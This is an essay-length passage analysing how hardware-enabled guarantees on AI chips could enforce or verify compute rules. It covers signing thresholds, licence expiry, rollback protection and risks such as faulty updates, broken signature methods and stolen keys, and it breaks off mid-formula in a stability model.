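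In their essay for the Institute for Progress, Ammann and Dalrymple call for secure updates both to patch vulnerabilities and to follow changes in policy. The same mechanism can deliver both, and a device cannot easily distinguish firmware that corrects how it counts operations from firmware that changes what the parties agreed to count. Governments that want repairs therefore also have to decide who may approve policy changes.

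Petrie and colleagues also argue that an existing framework could let states deal with each new problem without a new treaty. This would save the years needed to design and install new chips, but the parties would still have to agree on the new rule, and nobody has shown that rivals could do this quickly. The United States took a year to revise its export rule, even though it needed no foreign government's approval. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need a guarantee processor, since no update can stop a country from making chips without one.

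Changeable rules also let governments set strict rules on incomplete evidence and relax them later. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious incident after which states ban all very large workloads, then gradually allow the types they find safe. A government might accept a strict rule more readily if it knew the rule could be loosened. Updates that only loosen rules are also easier to deploy, because owners have a reason to install them voluntarily.

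### What a fixed limit does better

The clearest fixed alternative is the "fixed set", which Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod but only slowly with anything outside it. If someone adds a chip or alters the firmware, the chips should detect the change and stop working. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of less than 1 GB/s outside the pod, some 400 times lower than the bandwidth of the H800's NVLink.

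If the rules were fixed in hardware, inspectors would have to understand only one function and could certify it once, whereas a flexHEG's firmware could change faster than anyone could certify it. A fixed design could also omit the general-purpose rule checker, and a completely fixed one could omit the clock used to expire rules.

If the rules were fixed in hardware, no group of governments would need to sign updates. A deadlock among them could not shut down an industry, and a thief could not steal their keys to change the rules on millions of chips. A faction that took over the treaty body would gain no power over chips already in use. An attacker might still find a flaw shared by every pod, but could not create one by issuing bad firmware.

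A permanent limit is also a firmer promise. If two rival states agree to give up large training runs, each knows that no later vote can lift the limit on the other's chips. Buyers also know what a chip will still be able to do years later. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the United States define a set of security features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions. This exemption would appeal to buyers and sellers because they want protection against rule changes.

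A pod can even cap computation without counting operations, since an isolated rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations. But if efficiency triples each year, the same rack could match the results of a 10^26-operation run in about four weeks by its fourth year.

The set of chips is hard to keep fixed because chips fail. Someone would have to authorise each replacement, which brings back the need for a key and someone to control it. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question. Leaving failed chips in place would avoid this, but the pod would steadily lose capacity.

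New training methods could also let developers get round the limit on outside communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and that one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 GB. A 1 GB/s link can send that in 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of the 38 minutes between updates.

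Sending a trillion-parameter model over one such link would take 33 minutes, compared with 28 seconds if each of the 72 chips had its own link. A limit for the whole pod would therefore be much stronger than a limit for each chip. Ansari cites researchers who find it unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices, which could then pass updates between otherwise isolated pods.

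### A fixed function with an adjustable number

Some designs fix what the hardware does but let an authority change one number. In the "adjustable cap" that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip may exchange data with a limited number of other chips. A regulator can raise or lower that limit, and the chips check it periodically.

Under offline licensing, a regulator gives each chip a licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used up its allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add this to existing chips with fairly common security features within a year. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the authority would normally renew licences automatically but could refuse in dangerous situations, so the system could act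 as a pause button.

These functions are simpler to audit than a general ruleset, but they can still give the authority great power. If a regulator can refuse every licence, it can switch off every chip. Hardware limits on the values it can set would reduce that power. For example, a chip might accept a cap on training runs only if the cap is between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, so whoever held the signing key could neither ban small runs nor permit unlimited ones.

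If the cap began at 10^26 and fell to a third each year, it would reach the lower bound after 4.2 years. That is slightly longer than Petrie and Aarne expect a new generation of chips to take to displace the old one in frontier work, so a bounded cap could keep pace with better training methods for about one generation. If efficiency grew fivefold each year, a cap that kept pace would reach the bound in less than three years. A bounded cap also could not add a safety test or correct a bad definition of an operation.

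### Promises for a fixed term

Petrie and colleagues also propose binding commitments, in which chip owners choose their own rules and cannot remove them for a set period. The chips prove to others that the commitment is in force. Two rival companies could each promise not to exceed 10^26 operations for a year, without giving a regulator or foreign government control over their hardware.

The danger is that either side could start a large run as soon as a commitment expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties promise to renew early. If they had to renew three months before expiry, a missed renewal would give the other side three months' warning. So that neither side has to commit all its chips first, the parties could take turns committing a few at a time.

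The longer the commitment, the more the cap can weaken. If efficiency triples each year, the cap permits models three times as demanding by the end of a one-year commitment, and about 1.3 times as demanding by the end of a three-month one. A shorter commitment also limits the damage from a badly written rule, but it gives the rival less assurance.

A commitment cannot stop an owner from using other chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore see limited value in enforcing rules only at selected data centres, since a developer willing to break them openly could work elsewhere. Commitments also make repairs awkward. If owners could install any new firmware during the term, they could remove their own restrictions, so the other party might have to approve urgent fixes.

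### Matching the design to the purpose

The case for updates is strongest for verification. Governments will want to verify new things as AI changes, and they can refuse reports from old firmware instead of forcing anyone to install the new version. The main objections to changeable rules concern enforcement, where whoever approves an update can restrict somebody else's chips.

| Purpose | Best fit | Main reason |
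|---|---|---|
| Proving how someone used chips | Verification-only flexHEG with voluntary updates | It can support new claims without giving anyone control of the chips |
| Reassuring a rival for a few months | Binding commitment | Owners restrict themselves, and mistakes expire |
| Capping training for one generation of chips | Adjustable number within fixed bounds | The cap can follow efficiency gains, and the authority's power is limited |
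| Keeping exported chips out of large clusters | Fixed set | Buyer and seller need not trust each other with a key, though better distributed training would weaken the limit |
| Enforcing safety rules that nobody has written yet | Fully changeable ruleset | A fixed function cannot apply a new kind of test |

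## How is a rule changed, and what limits the change?

A changeable ruleset needs a procedure that lets only the agreed parties change it. Suppose a group of states holds fifteen votes, and any ten are enough to approve new firmware. Version 41 caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and the states want version 42 to lower the cap to 3 × 10^25.

### From proposal to installation

In a system like the one Petrie and Aarne describe, the change could go through eight steps.

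1. Engineers publish the source code of version 42. Every government and chip owner can read and compile it, and if they all use the same tools and settings, they should get identical files.
2. Each government computes the file's hash. The file contains its own version number and expiry date, so nobody can alter either without changing the hash.
3. The governments that approve the change sign the hash with their private keys.
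4. A data centre's operator obtains the file and the signatures by any route and loads them into the devices.
5. The guarantee processor computes the hash for itself and checks the signatures against public keys that the factory stored in the device. It ignores unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, and stops once it has counted ten valid votes.
6. It compares the file's version number with a counter in secure memory, which stands at 41, and rejects any file whose number is not higher.
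7. It starts the new firmware and raises the counter to 42.
8. It can now sign an attestation that it is running version 42, which the owner can show to other governments.

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the signature check. On its own, this check would let an owner reinstall version 41 the next day, because the old file's signatures are still valid. The version counter prevents this rollback.

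If the device begins the seventh step by raising the counter and version 42 then fails to start, it has no firmware it is allowed to run. If it waits too long to raise the counter, the owner can go back to the old cap. It could raise the counter after a short self-test. If a fault appeared later, the approvers could reissue the code of version 41 as version 43, but this would work only if the device could still load updates. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues listed recovery from a faulty update as a matter for further work.

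### How many signatures?

Under k-of-n approval, an update needs at least k of the n votes, so a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. With n = 15 and k = 10, if a state holds five votes, the other ten can still approve the update, so the state needs six to block it.

The error could matter in a treaty. Three major states might take five votes each, believing that each had a veto, but if an update needs ten votes, any two of them could pass it without the third. At most two states can have a veto under that rule, because each veto requires six of the 15 votes. If an update needs eleven votes, five are enough for a veto, so all three states would have one.

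The threshold also determines how many keys the system can lose and still approve updates, and how many votes would have to be cast twice, once for each of two conflicting updates, for both to pass. The table assumes one key per vote.

| Votes required, out of 15 | Votes needed to block | Keys that can be lost before updates become impossible | Votes that must sign both of two conflicting updates |
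|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a supermajority could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. They therefore focus on a small set of approvers, all of whom must sign. Smaller states could join together as one approver. Unanimity makes it hard to pass a rule that serves one group's political aims, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk stop the others from acting on it.

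A unanimity requirement is also fragile. If a fire destroyed an approver's only key, nobody could approve another update, not even one to replace the key. An approver could reduce this risk by keeping five keys in different places and needing any three of them to give its approval.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number within a range set by the firmware. In the example, adding a new kind of rule might take ten votes, but eight could move the training cap anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27. The governments could then lower the cap quickly after an incident. But those in the minority would have to find both ends of the range acceptable, because eight votes could set the cap at 10^24 and stop all frontier training.

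An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of votes required. Ten approvers could therefore vote to remove the other five, unless changes to the list required more than ten votes.

### Why rules expire

Governments cannot rely on sending a "stop" message to a chip, because the chip's owner can block it. But the owner cannot forge a signed renewal, so Petrie and colleagues consider a permission that expires unless renewed to be the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

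In the simplest version, each update specifies a lifetime, and the device locks down if no newer update arrives before that lifetime ends. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first versions, so that owners have to install repairs quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten the lifetime again if AI began developing so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

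Alternatively, the firmware could stay in place while the approvers regularly issue a licence, a small signed file that names the oldest firmware version they still allow. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if it has gone too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the version named. To force a change, the approvers raise the minimum version in the next licence, for example from 41 to 42.

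An owner who has just received a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for three months. With 10,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, that owner could perform about 5.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for five runs at the old cap of 10^26, each more than three times the new cap. With a one-week licence, the same chips could perform only about 4 × 10^25 operations before the new cap took effect.

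Short-lived licences create more work for operators, especially at sites that keep their chips off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The licences could then arrive automatically, and no data could leave through that link.

Expiry dates also require a trustworthy clock. If an owner could set the clock back by a month every month, the old rules would never expire. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* therefore proposes protecting the clock with the same tamper detection as the rest of the device. Signed files that include their date of issue would provide a further check, since the current time cannot be earlier than the date on the newest file. If the clock lost power, the device could treat its rules as expired until it received a newly signed licence.

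### When the approvers cannot agree

If every approver must sign each new version and every version expires, one refusal can shut down all the chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules. This creates a new problem, which is easiest to see with three approvers, A, B and C.

Suppose two signatures are enough for an extension. All three approve version 42 with its lower cap, but A and B also secretly sign an extension of version 41 and load it on devices in some of their own data centres. Those devices cannot detect that version 42 exists, so they still allow the larger runs.

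A and B can also refuse to extend the old rules when talks fail. C's signature alone is not enough to extend them, so every device stops when its firmware expires. But A and B could sign an extension and keep the file to themselves, so that only C's devices stopped. Their threat of a shutdown would then be much more credible, because carrying it out would not hurt them.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Parties who can secretly keep the old rules alive | Parties who can stop every device after talks fail |
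|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If an extension takes e of n signatures, then e parties can keep the old rules in force, and n − e + 1 can stop every device by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing the threshold reduces one danger only by increasing the other. Adding approvers reduces both. With five approvers and a threshold of three, either abuse would take three parties, but all five would have to agree on every new rule.

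Aarne and Petrie also consider the case for keeping the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only while every major party consents. The power to refuse an extension could also help a group of approvers obtain stricter safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits. They think a veto would be easier to accept if it stopped only the chips used for research and development and let hospitals and businesses keep running finished models. The device would then have to distinguish the two uses reliably.

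### Installing late and signing twice

Rollback protection stops anyone who installs a new version of the rules from going back to an old one. This prevents a state from installing version 42, showing its rivals the attestation and then returning to version 41. But it also makes delay more attractive, because the last state to update gains an advantage over rivals that can't go back. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could quietly wait until its rivals had updated, when it alone could still break the new rule.

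Licence expiry limits how long an owner can benefit from delaying an update. A common start date for the new rule could remove most of that benefit. For example, owners would load version 42 in March, but every device would keep applying the old cap until 1 April, when all licences for version 41 expired, so nobody would lose anything by installing early. This would not work for an emergency rule that had to take effect at once, because devices that had not yet received it could use the old cap until their licences expired.

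The parties could check for secret extensions by requiring each device to attest to its version, but this would not cover chips that a state had falsely reported missing.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a guarantee processor could also hold each approver's private key and refuse to sign conflicting files. For example, when approver A signs version 42 for April to June, A's signing device records this in protected memory. If A later tries to extend version 41 over the same months, the device detects the overlap and refuses to sign. The device also adds a serial number or time stamp to everything it signs. They leave the details to further research.

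A state will want a second copy of its key in case its signing device fails, but a second device with its own memory would have no record of what the first had signed. The two devices could share a record, but then every signature would require both. Alternatively, the state could accept that if its device breaks, it loses its vote until the other states approve a new key. The enclosure also has to withstand tampering by the government that owns it, since that government would need to open only one device to sign whatever it likes.

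Signing devices could provide useful evidence even when nobody is cheating. A government can prove it signed an update by showing the signature. Petrie and Aarne note that it would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key to prove it did not sign one.

### What existing update systems already do

Ordinary software updates already use many of these mechanisms. Work on The Update Framework, an open specification for secure updates, began in 2009 after researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It uses different keys for different tasks. Root keys, kept offline, determine which other keys to trust. A second set of keys is used to approve the files that users may install, and a third to sign a list of the latest versions. An automated process uses a timestamp key to confirm regularly that this list is current.

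Each job can require signatures from several keys, so a thief who steals fewer than the required number cannot approve a false file. The holders of the remaining root keys can then replace the stolen ones. If a thief has enough root keys to approve changes, safe recovery is nearly impossible, according to the specification.

The framework also identifies each key by its hash, and flexHEG's designers could do the same. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode instead identifies signers by names in a table, so one party could cast two votes if the table listed the same key under two names.

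Anti-rollback counters are simpler, and makers of phones and games consoles often build them from one-time fuses. Installing a new security version blows another fuse, and the chip then refuses firmware with a lower version number. Fuses keep their state without a battery, but a chip can run out of them. Espressif's ESP32, a common microcontroller, has room for 32 steps. That would last eight years with an update every three months, but under six hours with an update every ten minutes, which Davidad wants to make possible. A counter in rewritable memory can go much higher, but if a power failure reset it to zero, the device would accept every old version again.

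| Attack | The Update Framework | Anti-rollback counter | What a flexHEG would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling an old version | The client rejects versions older than the latest it knows | The chip refuses lower numbers | A counter inside the secure enclosure |
| Withholding a new version | The client notices that its information is out of date | No protection | A device that stops when its licence expires |
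| Combining files from different versions | A signed list shows which versions belong together | Protects only the files it covers | One signed list for the firmware and its settings |
| Jumping to a very high version number | The client must be able to recover and accept later updates | No protection by itself | A limit on how far the number can rise at once |

The third attack matters if governments can change settings separately from the firmware. An owner might combine version 42 with an old settings file that still contains the higher cap. The fourth could happen by accident. If the approvers signed a file with the highest number the counter could store, the device would reject every later update as too old.

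The Update Framework and flexHEGs differ mainly in who the attacker is. The Update Framework protects users who want updates from outsiders who interfere with delivery, and it leaves each application to decide what to do when an update fails to arrive. A flexHEG's owner may want to avoid updates, so the device has to stop working if an update doesn't arrive. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signed "heartbeats" the framework's most controversial part because they address quite a narrow threat. That threat is central for a flexHEG that enforces rules.

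The timestamp key also gives its holder more power on a flexHEG. In ordinary software, the key can safely stay online because a thief cannot use it to approve new files, and if its holder stops signing, users can generally keep the software they have. On a flexHEG, anyone able to withhold the regular signature could switch off every chip, so licences would also need signatures from several parties.

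Uptane, an update standard for vehicles, also lists blocked updates as a threat. Software designers already reuse parts of these systems. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, for example, uses The Update Framework to replace root keys, check versions, enforce expiry dates and prevent rollback. FlexHEG designers could reuse parts of these systems for much of the update process, but they would still have to develop the signing devices and decide how to handle failed negotiations.

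### Rules about future rules

Thresholds determine who can change the rules, but they do not limit which changes those parties can agree to. To prevent some changes entirely, a device needs a layer of code that no update can alter.

A ratchet is the easiest limit of this kind to build. Suppose the permanent code accepts a new training cap only if it is at least as high as the current one. The cap starts at 10^24 operations, and the approvers later raise it to 10^25. If they then try to lower it to 3 × 10^24, the device rejects the change, even if all of them have signed it. Owners therefore know that the cap on their chips will never be lowered. A ratchet in the other direction would let the cap fall but never rise, which would reassure a state that feared its rivals would later relax the limit.

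A ratchet also makes mistakes permanent. If the approvers entered a cap of 10^27 instead of 10^26, they could not lower it. A ratchet can also leave a loophole unless the permanent layer covers the code that counts operations as well as the cap. An update could otherwise tighten the rule without changing the cap, by counting repeated calculations that the code used to ignore. A run that had just fitted under the cap could then exceed it.

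A list of permitted workloads can work as a ratchet too, if the device accepts only new lists that contain everything on the old one. Rulesets written as arbitrary programs are much harder to compare, because no general procedure can determine whether one program permits everything another does.

Aarne and Petrie point out that governments can get nearly the same effect without permanent code by making updates voluntary, since owners can then ignore any update that reduces their freedom. But owners can also ignore a repair that closes a loophole they are using, and governments cannot later add a new kind of control.

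Withholding new models could still put pressure on owners who refuse a firmware update. Aarne and Petrie describe research chips that would send an advanced model only to devices running firmware with the latest safeguards. This would work only if the models never left the sealed devices unencrypted.

### Why "backdoor" is hard to define

Davidad's original vision requires a more ambitious limit, under which no future ruleset could add a backdoor, a kill switch or a requirement to phone home. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could achieve this, partly because the formal language for defining these terms would have to be general enough to cover rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what any rule could do.

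A harmful rule can look like an ordinary one. For example, a rule might require a licence for every large training run without instructing the chip to send anything. If the authority gave licences only to owners who reported all their work, the rule would in effect make reporting compulsory. The permanent layer could not detect this, because the authority would apply the condition outside the chip.

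Location checks raise a similar problem. A device might stop working unless a trusted server nearby answered its signals, since an answer would show roughly where the device was. But whoever ran the server could switch off the device by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous so that the server could not single out one device, though they note that an operator might refuse to answer anonymous signals.

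A broad definition of "kill switch" that covered everything that lets outsiders stop a chip would also forbid useful functions such as compulsory updates. Expiring firmware can stop a chip if the approvers refuse to renew it. A narrower definition would have to distinguish acceptable refusals from abusive ones, which depends on the approvers' reasons for refusing. Aarne and Petrie see the same difficulty with a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states. A limit on one chip design may affect only the country that makes it, even if the rule names no country.

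Formal verification would not reveal that a definition had missed a type of backdoor, and nobody could correct the definition once the chips had left the factory.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

The designers could guarantee some uses that future rules can never take away, instead of defining what those rules may not do. Under a baseline ruleset, a device whose firmware or licence expires would fall back to a small, permanent set of permissions rather than lock down completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights.

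Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permission. The first allows any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, much like the fixed set. The second allows workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Most chips that serve users might then never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

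A baseline that let hospitals and businesses keep running approved models would reduce the damage from a failed negotiation, and the approvers might not need the power to extend old rules. States might also accept majority voting, since they could fall back on the baseline if they disliked a new rule. Even with a baseline, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

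The baseline is hard to set because one that allows too much leaves the rules with little force, and one that allows too little is hardly better than a complete shutdown. It also becomes more generous over time, because training gets more efficient and nobody can tighten the baseline. For example, eight Rubin GPUs running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed would take nearly seven months to perform 10^24 operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, four years later the same chips could match the results of that run in two and a half days.

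Permanently approving a model is also risky, because people may discover a dangerous use long after its release. The parties must decide who can grant such approvals. If each state could approve its own workloads, it could exempt itself from the common rules.

Flaws in the baseline are the most serious problem. The version counter normally makes a device refuse old firmware, but the baseline has to be an exception, or owners could not rely on it. If the baseline's code failed to measure the traffic on one network port, an owner could let the licences on thousands of devices expire so that they return to the baseline, then connect them through that port into one large cluster.

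The approvers could write a repair but could not force the owner to install it. If they could replace the baseline without the owner's consent, they could also replace it with a stricter one, and the baseline would no longer protect anyone. Other devices could refuse to exchange data with unrepaired ones, but this would not stop an owner with enough unrepaired devices to train a model without the others. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline ruleset technically very challenging for early versions of flexHEG, though they think designers could perhaps add one later.

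## What risks do changeable rules create?

Updates can make a rule worse as well as fix it. Approvers may use them against a rival, sign faulty code or fail to approve any update, and an attacker may forge or steal the approvers' signatures. A state might also escape the rules and then use its veto over updates to keep everyone else bound by them.

### Misuse by the approvers

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority that can slow down one state's chips might use that power to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Other updates could make chip owners report what they run, or could block models that a government dislikes.

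The US export rules of 2022 and 2023 set a precedent for using technical limits mainly to target one country, China. If the Nvidia H800s already in China had needed regular licences signed in Washington, the 2023 revision could have shut them down.

A veto lets a major state block a rule aimed at its own industry, but smaller states, companies and citizens have no veto. If every approving government wanted to stop a tool that helps dissidents avoid censorship, a unanimity requirement would not protect its users. A permanent set of permissions could protect small-scale uses, but early devices would probably lack one. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states write limits on the system into their laws or constitutions and put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices.

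Licences for individual devices are easier to abuse than general rules, because a government could refuse one university's application while everyone else's chips kept running. Aarne and Petrie propose that a device accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. This would also let one friendly state protect a user whom all the others considered dangerous.

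The most complete way to address this risk is to build devices that verify claims but enforce no rules. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a device gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, because its owner always knows which claim it is proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. In practice, that freedom depends on courts to protect it, since a government could fine or imprison an owner who refuses. Aarne and Petrie answer that information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a determined state. They add that governments convinced that AI is dangerous would oversee it anyway, and that flexHEGs could make this oversight more private and give more states a say in it.

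Buyers already fear remote shutdown. The National (2025) cited media reports that China had blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 chips while it investigated alleged backdoors. Nvidia replied that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The latest statements from both sides are about smuggling and export controls. Nvidia's chief executive told a US Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence technology to help detect and prevent chip smuggling (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry objected to US policy on chip exports (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

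### Updates that break the machine

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the company's program and the small data files that describe the attacks it should look for. A type of file introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

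The mistake did no harm for months, because every earlier file had accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the new entries required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed the problem because it also assumed there were 21 values. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

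The faulty file contained settings, not code, which matters because Petrie and Aarne suggest letting a smaller majority change a number within an agreed range. That may make political sense, but a new number needs as much testing as new firmware. Lowering a training cap from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations could expose an error that no earlier value had triggered.

Certification would not necessarily have caught the CrowdStrike fault. Microsoft's certification tests each new version of CrowdStrike's software with the data files in use at the time, so certified software can still crash when it reads a later file. A certified guarantee processor could likewise crash when it reads a later ruleset.

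CrowdStrike had sent the file out without a staged rollout. It now releases such files to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers choose when to install them. Both remedies are awkward for a compulsory rule, because owners who update early face the restriction before others do, and owners who can choose the date can delay. To share the burden, each approver could test the new firmware on, say, 1 per cent of its country's chips before everyone else installs it. Those chips would have to apply the new rule during the test, or an error like CrowdStrike's could stay hidden until the rule took effect everywhere.

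A crash in a guarantee processor on the accelerator's only data path would stop the accelerator. If a $10 billion data centre loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $5.5 million. The corrected firmware would need a higher version number and new signatures. A small, separate program that can still check and load an update when the main firmware fails would shorten the interruption. In a verification-only configuration without compulsory updates, the owner could wait until others had tested the new version, since the device's attestations would show which version it was running.

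### When nobody signs

Approvers can also stop chips by letting licences expire. Suppose all licences last 13 weeks and expire on the same day, and a dispute prevents the approvers from signing anything for four weeks. If the expiry date falls within those four weeks, every device stops until signing resumes; otherwise, none stop. If the dispute begins at a random time, the chance of a complete shutdown is 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

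If the expiry dates are spread evenly over the 13 weeks, about 7.7 per cent of licences run out each week. By the end of the fourth week, about 31 per cent of devices have stopped. A device whose licence expires during the gap stays idle for two weeks on average, so the average loss across all devices is about 0.6 weeks of work, the same under both arrangements. But with staggered dates, an owner can move urgent work to devices that are still running. However, owners whose licences expire last can keep using an old rule for up to 13 weeks longer than their rivals.

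Early renewal works better. If the approvers issue a new 13-week licence every week, each device still has 12 weeks left when they miss their first signature, so a four-week dispute stops nothing. In general, devices keep running as long as

length of the dispute ≤ licence lifetime − time between renewals

A five-week licence renewed every week would also survive the dispute, and an owner could ignore a new rule for at most five weeks instead of 13. Such a licence protects against accidents and slow negotiations, but if an approver wants a shutdown and the others cannot extend the licences alone, it only delays the shutdown.

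### When a signature method fails

Each device checks updates using public keys and a signature method installed at the factory. If someone finds a mathematical flaw in the method, an attacker may be able to calculate the private keys from the public ones. Requiring ten signatures then adds little protection if all ten approvers use the same method, because the attacker can repeat the calculation for each key.

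Such a flaw can appear late, as it did in HAWK, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

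HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after Anthropic published it.

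HAWK was still an experimental system, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), so no product had to change. The attack also does not affect the other candidates. In that sense the review process worked. But a flexHEG's designers have to choose a method before manufacture, and the chip may stay in frontier use for three or four years. If an attack appeared during those years, the method would already be built into millions of devices.

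Petrie and Aarne prefer quantum-resistant signatures partly because AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. These methods are mostly newer than the ones they replace, so fewer people have tried to break them. Anthropic points out that SIKE, another quantum-resistant candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's second result is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES. It does not break the full cipher, which flexHEGs would use to encrypt bulk traffic.

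If the signature method is part of the updatable firmware, the approvers can replace it, but they have to sign the replacement with the old method, so they need to act before an attacker can forge their signatures and send a false update. They cannot replace a method stored in permanent memory, such as the one secure boot uses for its first check. An attacker who broke that method could start false firmware on any device, regardless of later updates.

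The best defence is to require two signatures made with unrelated methods, so that an attacker has to break both. Designers could also use much longer keys than they think necessary. A key twice the required length would have offset the loss of strength in HAWK. Slow methods and long signatures are a small drawback here, since a device checks signatures only when it starts or loads an update or licence.

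If the signature method were broken, owners could also forge attestations, so verification-only devices are at risk too. Each device could create a new key and sign it with the old one, but only while nobody could forge the old key's signatures. Once someone could, inspectors might have to visit the devices to replace their keys. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, each with its own signing key, they would have to replace about four times as many keys as the number of seals the IAEA checks worldwide in a year.

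### Stolen keys

Someone who steals enough signing keys can approve a rule update without breaking the cryptography. If an update needs ten of 15 votes, an outsider has to steal ten keys, but a bloc that already holds nine votes has to steal only one. Ten separate thefts of well-protected keys are unlikely, but if most governments keep their keys in the same model of signing device, a single flaw in that model is a more realistic threat.

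A thief with enough keys could remove a cap, shut down the chips or replace the list of approvers. The thief might also be able to sabotage a model less visibly. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that altered firmware could bias a model while it is running, for example by making it write insecure code. A guarantee processor that can change data on its way to the accelerator would be well suited to this kind of attack.

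Devices could accept an update only after its hash had been in a public log for a week. This would give the real approvers time to notice an update forged with stolen signing keys and send out new keys before it took effect. Urgent repairs would also have to wait a week unless the approvers kept a faster procedure, and a thief with the keys would try to use that procedure too.

### One state escapes

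Suppose three states, A, B and C, must all sign every update. A secretly finds a firmware flaw that lets it remove the training cap from its own chips. B and C discover this and want to lift their own caps, but they need A's signature for that update. A can refuse and remain the only state training without a cap. If B and C also need A's signature to extend their current licences, A can let their chips shut down.

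With 100,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, A could perform about 5.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for a single run 54 times a cap of 10^26. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make major states refuse an enforced ruleset.

Secret cheating on this scale has happened before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The United States could have restarted its own programme at any time, but a ruleset enforced by the chips would take that kind of option away from the side that complied.

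If A has to open its devices one by one, its advantage grows slowly and the others have time to respond. A firmware flaw is worse because it may work on every device at once. The software attack on IBM's 4758 was of this kind. B and C could use A's method on their own chips if they found it, but that might take months. They could also make chips without guarantee processors, but this is slow. Aarne and Petrie consider the delay an advantage in normal times because it gives others warning that a state is leaving. After a one-sided failure, however, the delay prolongs A's lead.

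An exit clause would limit the damage. For example, it might let each state release its own chips unilaterally after 14 days' public notice. A would still gain something, because its 100,000 GPUs could perform about 8.5 × 10^26 operations during the notice period. The clause would also give every state a legal way out, so the ruleset would bind a state only until 14 days after it gave notice.

### What the stability model assumes

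Aarne and Petrie use their model of a two-sided race to ask when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They set the value of staying in at 1. W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected values are therefore

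first defector: W × (1 − p) × q

its rival: W × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

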